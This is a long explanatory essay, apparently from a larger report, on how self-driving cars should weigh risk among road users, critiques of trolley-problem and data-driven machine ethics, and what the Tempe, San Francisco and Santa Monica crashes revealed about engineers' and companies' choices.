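Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which didn't calculate risk. They gave the principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

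Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the team looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

| Group | Ethical planner compared with the selfish one, by estimated risk |
|---|---|
| The self-driving car | Similar, with a slight shift of risk towards it |
| All other road users | Clearly lower |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Lower still by comparison, though they remained at higher risk than others |

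Both planners that considered risk did better for everyone than the standard one. Pedestrians and cyclists gained more from the ethical planner than the car lost. If that held on real roads, there would be less reason to fear that buyers have to sacrifice themselves for strangers, since they would give up very little for most of the protection.

The simulated accidents give weaker support. When the team added up the harm from collisions in the simulation, other road users fared about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but inaccuracies in the risk model would be a serious problem. A planner that minimises a particular estimate of risk should score well on that estimate, so the accidents were the more independent check.

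*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) later found a similar trade-off, using a planner that can minimise risk from the point of view of any one road user or of all of them together. The collective setting reduced total risk the most but put the car at slightly higher risk, which the researchers consider similar to how people drive. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes another planner, which builds on the Munich one and is meant to better predict where other road users will go.

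When TUM (2023) announced the Munich planner's publication in a journal, it had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it in traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR. A road test would include people who respond to what the car does, which the simulation did not.

### Duties as limits

In a 2015 book chapter, the Stanford engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton considered which moral considerations in driving belong in the cost function and which should be constraints. A car that treats a solid centre line as a constraint will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van. Most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round, so the line is better treated as a cost. Avoiding people is a stronger duty. Gerdes and Thornton proposed that a car should first avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles unless this conflicts with the first duty, and then other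 objects.

Every path carries some chance of hitting somebody, so a car under an absolute duty not to endanger anyone could never drive. This is a version of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The duty has to become a limit on risk, like the Munich planner's maximum. In an emergency where every path exceeds the limit, a planner with strict constraints has no permitted path to return. Engineers usually deal with this by letting the planner exceed the limit at a very high penalty. The duty then becomes a penalty to weigh against other factors, in the situation where a believer in duties would most want it to hold.

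Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, tried to avoid comparing harms altogether. In 2017 its researchers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about what a careful driver owes to others. The best known gives the minimum distance to a vehicle in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

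Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can ($b_{\max}$) while the rear one keeps accelerating at rate a for its response time ρ. The rear vehicle then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before stopping, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers.

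Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is about 40 metres. If all the assumptions hold and the rear car keeps that distance, it can't hit the front one. Similar rules cover the gap between vehicles side by side, right of way and places with poor visibility. A further rule requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

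The advantage over a weighted sum is that an engineer can check whether a car kept its distance without deciding how much weight to give a broken leg. But the designers still make a moral choice when they set the assumptions. If they assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the minimum distance drops to 32 metres and no longer protects anyone who brakes harder. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, report the criticism that the model's assumptions about other road users may be too simple for mixed traffic.

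The rules also concern blame more than the distribution of risk. If both paths past the cyclist satisfy the rules, a car may take the same one every time, even if it injures twice as many cyclists as the other. A manufacturer could use such rules to exclude some paths and a cost function to choose among the rest, which is close to what Gerdes and Thornton had in mind.

### Who chooses the weights

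Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum risk open. They say that all road users should agree on them, though countries or individuals might reasonably want different settings, and that the next step is to study what users prefer. Preferences about the weights would have to be combined, just as answers to crash dilemmas do, and letting each passenger set the weights would bring back the problems of the ethical knob.

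Himmelreich would leave the matter to political institutions, which already make similar but cruder decisions. Geisslinger and colleagues note that every speed limit is an implicit judgment about how much danger is acceptable in exchange for mobility. German traffic law requires drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space in towns. A minimum gap is less precise than a limit on risk, but it is easy for cyclists to understand and for police to measure.

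Another candidate is the record of human drivers. Under the German commission's rules, quoted in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, licensing self-driving cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. If this test counted only total harm, cars could pass it despite the bull bar problem. If a switch to self-driving cars cut passenger deaths from 100 to 40 a year and raised cyclist deaths from 20 to 30, the total would fall from 120 to 70 and the cars would pass. A regulator who cares about how harm is distributed would have to apply the test to each group separately.

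### Whether anyone can estimate the harm

All of this depends on the risk estimates. The Munich planner allows for errors in predicting where people will go, but not for errors in detecting them or in steering the car. Chen and colleagues mention research that found differences in pedestrian detection by gender or race. If a car detects some people later than others, it will underestimate their risk for part of the approach and give them less room, even though its cost function contains nothing about race.

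Small errors in the estimates can change the choice of path. In the cyclist example, path 1 has the lower total according to the model. But if the cyclist's true risk is more than 25% higher than the model's figure on both paths, path 2 also has the lower total. The harm estimates come from American police records, which could plausibly be wrong by that much for a European cyclist.

Driving experience would correct such errors slowly. With the figures above, a million passes on path 1 would produce about five collisions with cyclists, and a million on path 2 would produce two or three. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Chen and colleagues cite a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, which found that it could take hundreds of millions of miles, and possibly hundreds of billions, to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Estimating the risk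 to cyclists separately at each passing distance would take even more miles.

These problems affect some uses of the estimates more than others. If a model overstates everybody's risk by the same factor, ranking the paths by average risk or by equality gives the same order, but a fixed maximum becomes too strict and the balance between safety and travel time shifts. A planner can also correctly predict that slowing down and leaving more room both help a cyclist without an accurate estimate of how much. The exact figures matter most when protecting one person means endangering another, as on path 2, where an engineer has to act on figures that nobody has yet been able to check.

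## Ethics as something people do: the objection to data-driven morality

Every approach so far puts a moral consideration into software, whether as a predicted vote, a constraint or a weight on the risk to a cyclist. Maya Indira Ganesh, who studies the culture and politics of technology, thinks ethics loses something essential in the process. She developed this objection in the paper *Entanglement* (2017), her doctoral dissertation at Leuphana University in Germany, *The ethical apparatus* (2021), and the book *Auto-Correct*. The book came out no earlier than February 2024, since its opening chapter, *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, mentions a news story from that month.

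According to a bookseller's description of Ganesh's book, the trolley problem led people to imagine ethical decision-making as "a data-driven enterprise rather than a human, social, or individualised practice." The Moral Machine is her main example. She argues in *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* that the project turns ethics from a human activity into a means of controlling how a car behaves and, through the car, what happens around it. She also predicts that statistical analysis will replace the ways people resolve moral conflicts.

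Two parents who disagree about whether a car should protect its passengers or a child in the road can argue about it. One may persuade the other, or they may settle on a rule that neither likes, but either way each learns what the other thinks and why. The Moral Machine's visitors never met, and the researchers averaged their choices. Averaging can hide how opinion divides, and it leaves the disagreement in place without requiring anyone to deal with it.

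### A fan that asks strangers whom to cool

Ganesh illustrates the complaint with *Ethical Things* (2016), an artwork by the designers Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini. A small electric fan with dials and an internet connection stands on a table between two people and has to choose which one to cool. Its dials take in facts about them, such as weight, religion, gender and level of education. If these don't settle the choice, the fan sends the question to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picks a person and types a short reason. In the designers' video, one worker chooses the heavier person, saying that fat people sweat more. Sometimes the worker doesn't know whom to choose.

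The designers meant the results to look ridiculous. Ganesh draws attention to the worker, whom the people at the table never see and who has no stake in where the fan points. Bonnefon and colleagues recruited participants for their 2015 surveys through the same website. The fan's workers at least had to give a reason, which visitors to the Moral Machine did not have to do.

But some of the absurdity comes from the facts the fan collects, since religion has nothing to do with feeling hot. A fan with a button for each person to press when they felt warm would also run on data, and it wouldn't seem strange. The artwork is a good argument against letting uninvolved strangers decide based on irrelevant facts, but a much weaker one against a survey that asks residents how fast cars should approach the crosswalk on their own street.

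### Responsibility and accountability

In her 2017 paper, Ganesh borrows the philosopher Judith Simon's distinction between responsibility and accountability. Responsibility requires intention, so only humans can have it. Accountability covers the wider network of people, organisations and machines whose interactions led to an outcome, whether or not anybody intended it.

Ganesh's example is a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Tesla running the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a white truck trailer that its software had mistaken for sky. Someone looking for the responsible person would soon settle on the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, but a question about accountability would also take in the software and the company, which had chosen a name that suggests the machine is in control. Ganesh finds a similar problem in the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space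 shuttle Challenger. People at NASA had known for over a year that seals on the booster rockets could fail in cold weather but, without meaning any harm, had slowly loosened their standards for acceptable risk.

Ganesh fears that programming ethics into cars would narrow this view again. If engineers have trained a car on a vast number of imagined crashes, a real crash starts to look like a wrong answer from the software. An investigator then has less reason to ask about the company's deadlines or the layout of the road.

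That could happen, but written rules can also make it easier to find out who decided what. Outsiders can spot the mismatch between an average and a sum in the Munich planner's formula because the team published it. They would learn much less from a neural network trained on human driving, or from the habits of an engineering department. Holding many parties responsible also has a weakness, because a company may welcome sharing the blame with twenty others. Ganesh asks how much responsibility each party should bear for a crash, but leaves the question open.

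### Driving as shared infrastructure

Ganesh owns a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner designed for rooms with right angles and low thresholds. It can't handle the layout and floors of her 1920s apartment in Berlin. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* she argues that self-driving cars also work when the world around them changes to suit them.

Ganesh describes driving as a large shared enterprise that includes city planning, public transport, the energy industry and insurance. Self-driving cars add maps, data networks and many suppliers (a 2017 chart by the investment firm Comet Labs listed 263 companies). They also depend on people who label images so that the software can learn what a pedestrian looks like. All of these people make decisions that affect who gets hurt. Ganesh argues that ethics must happen in the places where companies conceive the technology, in the car itself, in its data,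 and in the laws and audits around it.

She approves of developers who program language models not to give racist or misogynist answers, so she doesn't claim that software should be free of values. She objects that the trolley problem narrowed the discussion to one place, the car, and one moment, the crash.

Suppose a company's cars often fail to detect cyclists at dusk. The company could buy better cameras or take the cars off the road at sunset. It could also lobby for a law requiring every cyclist to carry a transmitter, which would reduce collisions by making cyclists compensate for the cars' poor detection. Ganesh argues that rules for governing the car are becoming rules for governing the world outside it, and the transmitter law would be a clear example. A crash dilemma can't cover this issue because it begins when the car is already on the road with somebody in front of it.

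### The argument in steps

One can reconstruct Ganesh's case as a formal argument with help from three other writers, though she doesn't present it as one. The argument doesn't depend on the separate claim that moral values have no common scale.

1. A moral judgement is something that a person makes and has to answer for.
2. People work out what they owe one another together, through institutions as well as in conversation.
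3. Two people who face the same case may rightly judge it differently.
4. A dataset of answers or a set of weights keeps people's verdicts but loses the person, the discussion and the differences.
5. If people accept such a program as the car's ethics, they will look less hard for ethical problems elsewhere.
6. Developers and regulators should therefore not accept it as the car's ethics.

### Human: somebody has to answer for it

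In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that moral judgement needs a person. Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and not just for anyone in a similar situation. For instance, a man deciding whether to move his mother into a nursing home can ask a doctor about her health and an accountant about the fees. But he can't hand over the decision itself, as he could his tax return, because he would still be the one who had sent his mother there.

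Sparrow adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Advice about forgiveness carries more weight from someone who has had something to forgive. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks engineers could at best build a shallow imitation of ethics.

In her dissertation, Ganesh imagines a Moral Machine player who believes that the car should sacrifice a pregnant woman to save a scientist who has just discovered a vaccine. The player might feel awful about choosing this, and worse about admitting it to other people. A program can make the same choice without feeling anything, which makes it tempting to give the program the decisions that people find hardest. Ganesh thinks that having uncomfortable and terrible feelings is what being human involves.

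These arguments are strong against anyone who hopes to build a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, with consciousness and free will. They also count against his explicit ethical agents, if reasoning about morality takes more than manipulating representations of it. They are weaker against a motion planner whose weights an engineer has chosen, because the planner only has to leave the cyclist enough room and doesn't need to feel remorse or give moral advice.

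Defenders of machine ethics also reply that software acts whether or not anyone has reflected on it. Bonnefon and colleagues made this point when they said that the car needs some rule in any case. An engineer who read Sparrow and left moral considerations out of the cost function would in effect be giving them a weight of zero.

Sparrow's argument does affect how people should describe what happened. If only people make moral judgements, the engineers and managers made this one, and after a crash their company can't excuse itself by saying the car decided. Ganesh can accept that, since she holds that only humans can bear responsibility.

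### Social: what the dilemma leaves out

Supporters of self-driving cars tell the public that to have fewer crashes, we must accept that algorithms will decide who dies in some of them. In *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2018), the design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi objects to this trade-off. She thinks it looks unavoidable only because the discussion begins with two bad options. People who really cared about deaths on the road, she argues, would ask why some groups are more vulnerable than others, and would rethink transport and the design of cities.

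On a road with no pavement, people who can't afford cars might have to walk to the bus stop along the edge of the traffic. A crash dilemma could be about whether a car should swerve to avoid one of them, but it couldn't include the option of building a pavement, which would protect all of them.

But even if the city builds the pavement, it must still decide how fast cars should drive past it, although the two decisions compete for money and attention. JafariNaimi's concern with vulnerable groups also depends on statistics, since nobody could show that pedestrians die more often in poor neighbourhoods without counting the deaths. She can consistently use figures about who gets hurt while rejecting a poll about whom to spare, because a death count describes a problem but doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. These critics object to treating data as a moral authority, so "data-driven"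 is a poor name for what they oppose.

A moral practice remains social when a machine carries out its results. Traffic lights enforce a rule that none of the drivers at the junction chose, and few people think the lights have replaced their morality. A commission and a parliament produced Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics, which now applies to software. A critic could answer that anyone can see a red light and complain about it, but the public can't see the weights in a cost function. That is a good reason to make companies disclose the weights, which they could do while still using them.

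### Individualised: Captain Vere's decision

In the dissertation, Ganesh draws on Foot to support the individual side of ethics, reading her as saying that debating the tram case is itself ethics, and that the way each of us reaches an answer is "entirely situated, and personal." Foot is an odd source for this view because she used the tram case to defend a general principle about duties, which she didn't limit to people in a particular situation.

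In *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), the British philosopher Peter Winch argued against Henry Sidgwick's view that if an action is right for one person, it must be right for anyone else in similar circumstances. His main example comes from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. An officer on a British warship falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from replying, so he hits the officer and kills him. Captain Vere regards Billy as innocent before God, but wartime naval law requires his death. Vere takes both claims seriously and has Billy hanged.

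Winch imagined himself in Vere's position and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy, but he didn't conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. He thought that someone who decides a case like this finds out what he can and cannot bring himself to do, and that another person may find out something different. Winch denied that this makes an action right whenever somebody thinks it is, but it does mean that two people can weigh the same considerations honestly and reach opposite decisions without either being mistaken.

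If Winch is right, there may be no single correct answer for researchers to extract from the Moral Machine's forty million decisions. Tailoring the program to each owner wouldn't solve the problem. Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed "ethics bots" that would infer a person's moral preferences from behaviour, such as choosing energy-saving settings on a thermostat, and then guide other machines, including cars. Ganesh accepts that this might work for heating a house but doubts that it would scale to a city. Winch's argument raises a different doubt, because a person may not know what he could bring himself to do until he faces the case, and a bot couldn't infer it from his thermostat settings.

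However, Vere was deciding about another man's life. If two captains may rightly decide differently, then whether Billy lives depends on whose ship he serves on. People tolerate something like this with drivers, since a German court may hear what a driver faced and excuse him for swerving in a panic. They have less reason to tolerate it from a manufacturer, whose engineers decide in advance for every car it sells. As the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques points out, an algorithm is more like a policy than an individual choice, and pedestrians need policies they can predict. Winch gives good grounds for denying that a car's rule captures what each of its passengers ought to do, but he gives pedestrians no reason to want the rule to vary from car to car.

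### "Only meant to provoke"

Several philosophers and engineers told Ganesh, in interviews for her dissertation, that they had never wanted a car to base its decisions on trolley problems. Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, said that ethics is something people do every day and cannot be confined to computation. He called the Moral Machine "more behavioural economics than ethics." The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong and the bioethicist Cansu Çanca described the trolley problem as an intuition pump, a device for raising questions that then need other methods.

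This weakens the charge that statistics will replace moral conflict, because it suggests that many of the people involved never intended that. Ganesh herself wrote in 2021 that the Moral Machine was not the basis for any actual proposal about the ethics of self-driving cars. She conceded too much, because Noothigattu and colleagues had used its data in 2017 to build a procedure for choosing between outcomes, and Kim and colleagues described their model of moral judgement as a step towards cars with human moral values. The interviewees can say what they intended by their own thought experiments, but these two teams plainly intended more than provocation. Neither team named a manufacturer that had adopted its work, so the replacement that Ganesh predicts has so far happened in research papers.

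Lin defended thought experiments in an email to Ganesh, arguing that scientific experiments also set up artificial conditions and nobody complains about those. Ganesh replies in her dissertation that science is a collective, planned and accountable enterprise, while a thought experiment is a way of reflecting. Lin's comparison suits Thomson's looping track, which changes one detail to see whether people's judgement changes. It is less convincing when thought experiments are used to guide how cars are built, because engineers normally repeat and extend a laboratory result before they rely on it, and no equivalent trial could confirm a verdict about the tunnel.

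Ganesh also claims that the focus on dilemmas drew attention away from other ethical problems. This probably did happen in the press. Millar recalled that he, Lin and Goodall received so many interview requests that they had to share them out. Ganesh suspects that industry benefits from this focus too, and compares the situation to the early debates about genetic engineering, in which geneticists ended up overseeing the ethics of their own research. The legal record is less worrying. The German commission met at the height of the publicity, yet only three of its twenty rules concern unavoidable crashes. Some of the Moral Machine's creators had also moved on to the statistical risks of ordinary driving by 2019. Even *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* describes the ethics of self-driving as a short-lived topic that has become less popular in the media.

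### What a developer should ship

Ganesh says in her dissertation that she is less concerned with finding a better ethical framework than with how the existing ones change what people mean by ethics. A developer might reasonably answer that the car still needs software by a deadline. Her closing chapter does contain proposals, though most concern the people around the car.

Ganesh wants ethics to mean industrial accountability. After a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors pursued the test driver rather than the company or the state that had allowed the testing. Ganesh wants stricter rules for tests on public roads and wants several industries held accountable for the results. The roboticist Alan Winfield told her that many AI developers never had to study the "boring stuff", such as code reviews and standards for reliable software. She also considers the working conditions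 of the people who label images an ethical issue in its own right.

She recommends that companies adopt practices that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors proposed for language models. Teams should document how they chose their data and ask whether the product helps people who are already badly off. Before release, they should hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the product has failed and work out why. Developers could start doing all of this now, and a team that imagined its car hitting a cyclist at dusk might well discover the camera problem before anyone was hurt.

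Ganesh would also start the discussion with the journeys people need to make, the energy and street space these take up, and the requirements of disabled people, rather than with an imagined crash. Some towns might conclude that they need more buses. She mentions Quayside, a high-tech district that a sister company of Google planned for Toronto and later abandoned. Ganesh attributes the cancellation to organised public resistance, while the company blamed economic uncertainty. Under either explanation, developers who ask what product to release are assuming that the public wants one.

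Ganesh's last two ideas are more abstract. From the philosopher Ramon Amaro she takes an ethics of refusal, in which people may decline to be represented in a machine's terms. Refusal makes sense for Black people who don't want the police to have better face recognition, but it is hard to apply to a woman crossing a dark road, who needs the approaching car to recognise her as a pedestrian. Ganesh acknowledges this difficulty, writing that being recognised and not being recognised are both precarious.

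She also proposes a "partial" ethics, an idea she develops from the geographer Louise Amoore. Every system has incomplete information about the world, so people should base how much they let it do, and how much support they give it, on the information it has. Applied to cars, this could mean that a company whose cars detect cyclists poorly at dusk has to keep the cars parked at dusk until it shows that detection has improved.

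During the hours the cars run, they still have to pass cyclists at some distance. Ganesh's proposals would affect who helps choose that distance and who has to answer for it after a collision. They don't determine whether it should be one metre or two, and the developer can't release the software until somebody has decided.

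## Whether cars face such choices, and what real crashes show

In the tunnel, bridge and failed-brake cases, a car is certain to hurt somebody but can choose whom. Many people who build self-driving cars think such cases will almost never occur, and that debating them misleads the public about what the cars can do.

### "Not the engineers"

John McDermid, a software safety specialist at the University of York, responded to the Moral Machine in The Conversation. He wrote that engineers design cars to avoid collisions where possible and otherwise to reduce speed at impact. The sensors can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, but he thought a car would need general AI, with something like a human's grasp of the world, to pick out a doctor or an athlete to save. He would not allow this even if it became possible.

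McDermid's point about doctors is sound, since a pedestrian's outline doesn't show her job. He is less convincing about general AI. A program doesn't need to understand morality to apply a weight that somebody else chose, and an ordinary image classifier can guess whether a figure is a child, though it will sometimes be wrong.

David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo, rejects the premise that cars face such choices. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he says that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't, because they design the car never to get into such a situation and never to react too late.

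In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues argued in more detail that to face a dilemma in any useful sense, a car would have to recognise it and still have enough control to carry out its choice. A car with that much warning and control could usually stop.

A rough calculation supports them, at least in towns. It assumes that the tyres can change a car's velocity by 7 metres per second every second, in any direction, and that the car must move two metres sideways to miss somebody.

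| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 11 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 21 m |

At 50 km/h, there is only a 3-metre range, from 11 to 14 metres ahead, in which a car could avoid a person by swerving but not by braking. If the person appears any closer, the car can't avoid them either way, and if they appear further away, it can stop in time. At 100 km/h the range is 34 metres, so "just brake" is a weaker answer on a fast country road.

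### Keeling's reply

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases. He calls one of them the "Not Going to Happen Argument". He replies that a simplified case is meant to isolate one feature, not to predict a crash. People can use it to find out whether that feature matters, then apply the answer to more complicated cases. For example, someone who decides that a passenger's life counts no more than a pedestrian's has learned something about where a car should drive in its lane, even if no car ever has to choose between the two.

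He also lists the argument that real crashes differ morally from trolley cases. For example, real crashes involve risks instead of certainties, and some of the people in them may have caused the danger. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison is helpful.

In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Rob Lawlor (2022) assumes that it is right to divert the trolley towards the one person. He still concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid somebody in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are divided among road users. This is close to the engineers' policy of braking in lane, but Lawlor had to argue for it, since such a policy is already an answer to the trolley problem.

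The other reply is that a rare event still needs a rule, as Bonnefon and colleagues argued in 2015 and a column in ZDNet Korea repeats. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* goes further. It calls the claim of extreme rarity disingenuous and suggests that companies avoid the subject because openness would be a public relations disaster. That may be true of some companies, but a claim that suits them can still be correct, and crash records are better evidence of how rare these choices are than the companies' motives.

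### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise, so the car was not yet fully self-driving. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The table is based on data the NTSB obtained from the car, which was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

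| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
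| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound and a plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people.

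The car had enough time to stop. It was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit her, and at its speed it needed roughly 140 feet to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

Those limits also affected braking just before the crash. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software held off for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It then braked as hard as the limits permitted, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded a warning and began to slow gently, even if harder braking would have made the crash less severe. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, braking at that rate from about a second before impact would have reduced the speed at which it hit Herzberg from 39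 mph to less than 20.

Uber told investigators that it had wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended a test car, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed hard braking. Uber's engineers were balancing the safety of people in and behind the car against the safety of anyone in front of it. They settled this moral question with a braking limit and a one-second delay, and relied on the operator to handle the remaining danger.

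Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber solved both problems and kept the Volvo system on.

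### Who answered for it

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

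In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Through these decisions, managers removed the main protection against a known weakness of the software.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county attorney announced in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez first faced a negligent homicide charge, according to Scripps News. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports.

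The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The description fits Vasquez only in part. She could have stopped the car at any moment, and Uber had forbidden phones. But people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Vasquez had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber designed a job that people predictably do badly and relied on it to keep pedestrians safe. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one held criminally liable.

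### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from engineering consultants.

The woman was crossing against the signal at the far side of a junction. The Cruise car accelerated towards her while she was in its lane, more than doubling its speed, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, where a human driver in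 a Nissan hit her and later fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car.

In a blog post, Cruise said that its car "unavoidably struck her". The consultants' analysis contradicts this. She entered the car's lane about 21 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and it would have missed her if it had started braking at once. Instead, it sent the braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. The car had tracked her until the Nissan hit her, but nobody had programmed it to slow down when a person was hit in the next lane.

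The car ran over her, stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later moved off again with her underneath. Its software had wrongly identified a side impact and was carrying out a pullover manoeuvre, which Cruise's engineers had intended as a safety measure. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip. The remote staff in Arizona connected when the car was already moving.

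Pulling over gets a stopped car out of traffic, which protects other drivers. Waiting for a person to look at the camera images first would protect anybody trapped underneath, but would block the lane for a while. Cruise's engineers had chosen between those two risks before the car left the depot. The consultants accepted that an attentive human driver would have found out what had happened before driving on.

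People at Cruise made a further moral decision the next day. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. California suspended the company's permit three weeks later. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Prosecutors did pursue the company in this case, though for its reporting and not for the driving. In late 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report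 to a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit the child with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. The child walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

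McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a summary of press coverage for business students, puts the speed at impact below 6 mph, but neither of the two federal accounts gives a figure. If that speed is right, the emergency braking worked well, and the Waymo did much better than the car in the Tempe crash.

It is harder to say whether 17 mph was too fast. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments earlier. Once the brakes take hold, a car that decelerates at 7 metres per second squared needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 1.5 metres from 10 mph. A driver who had noticed the queue and the time of day might have driven at 10 mph.

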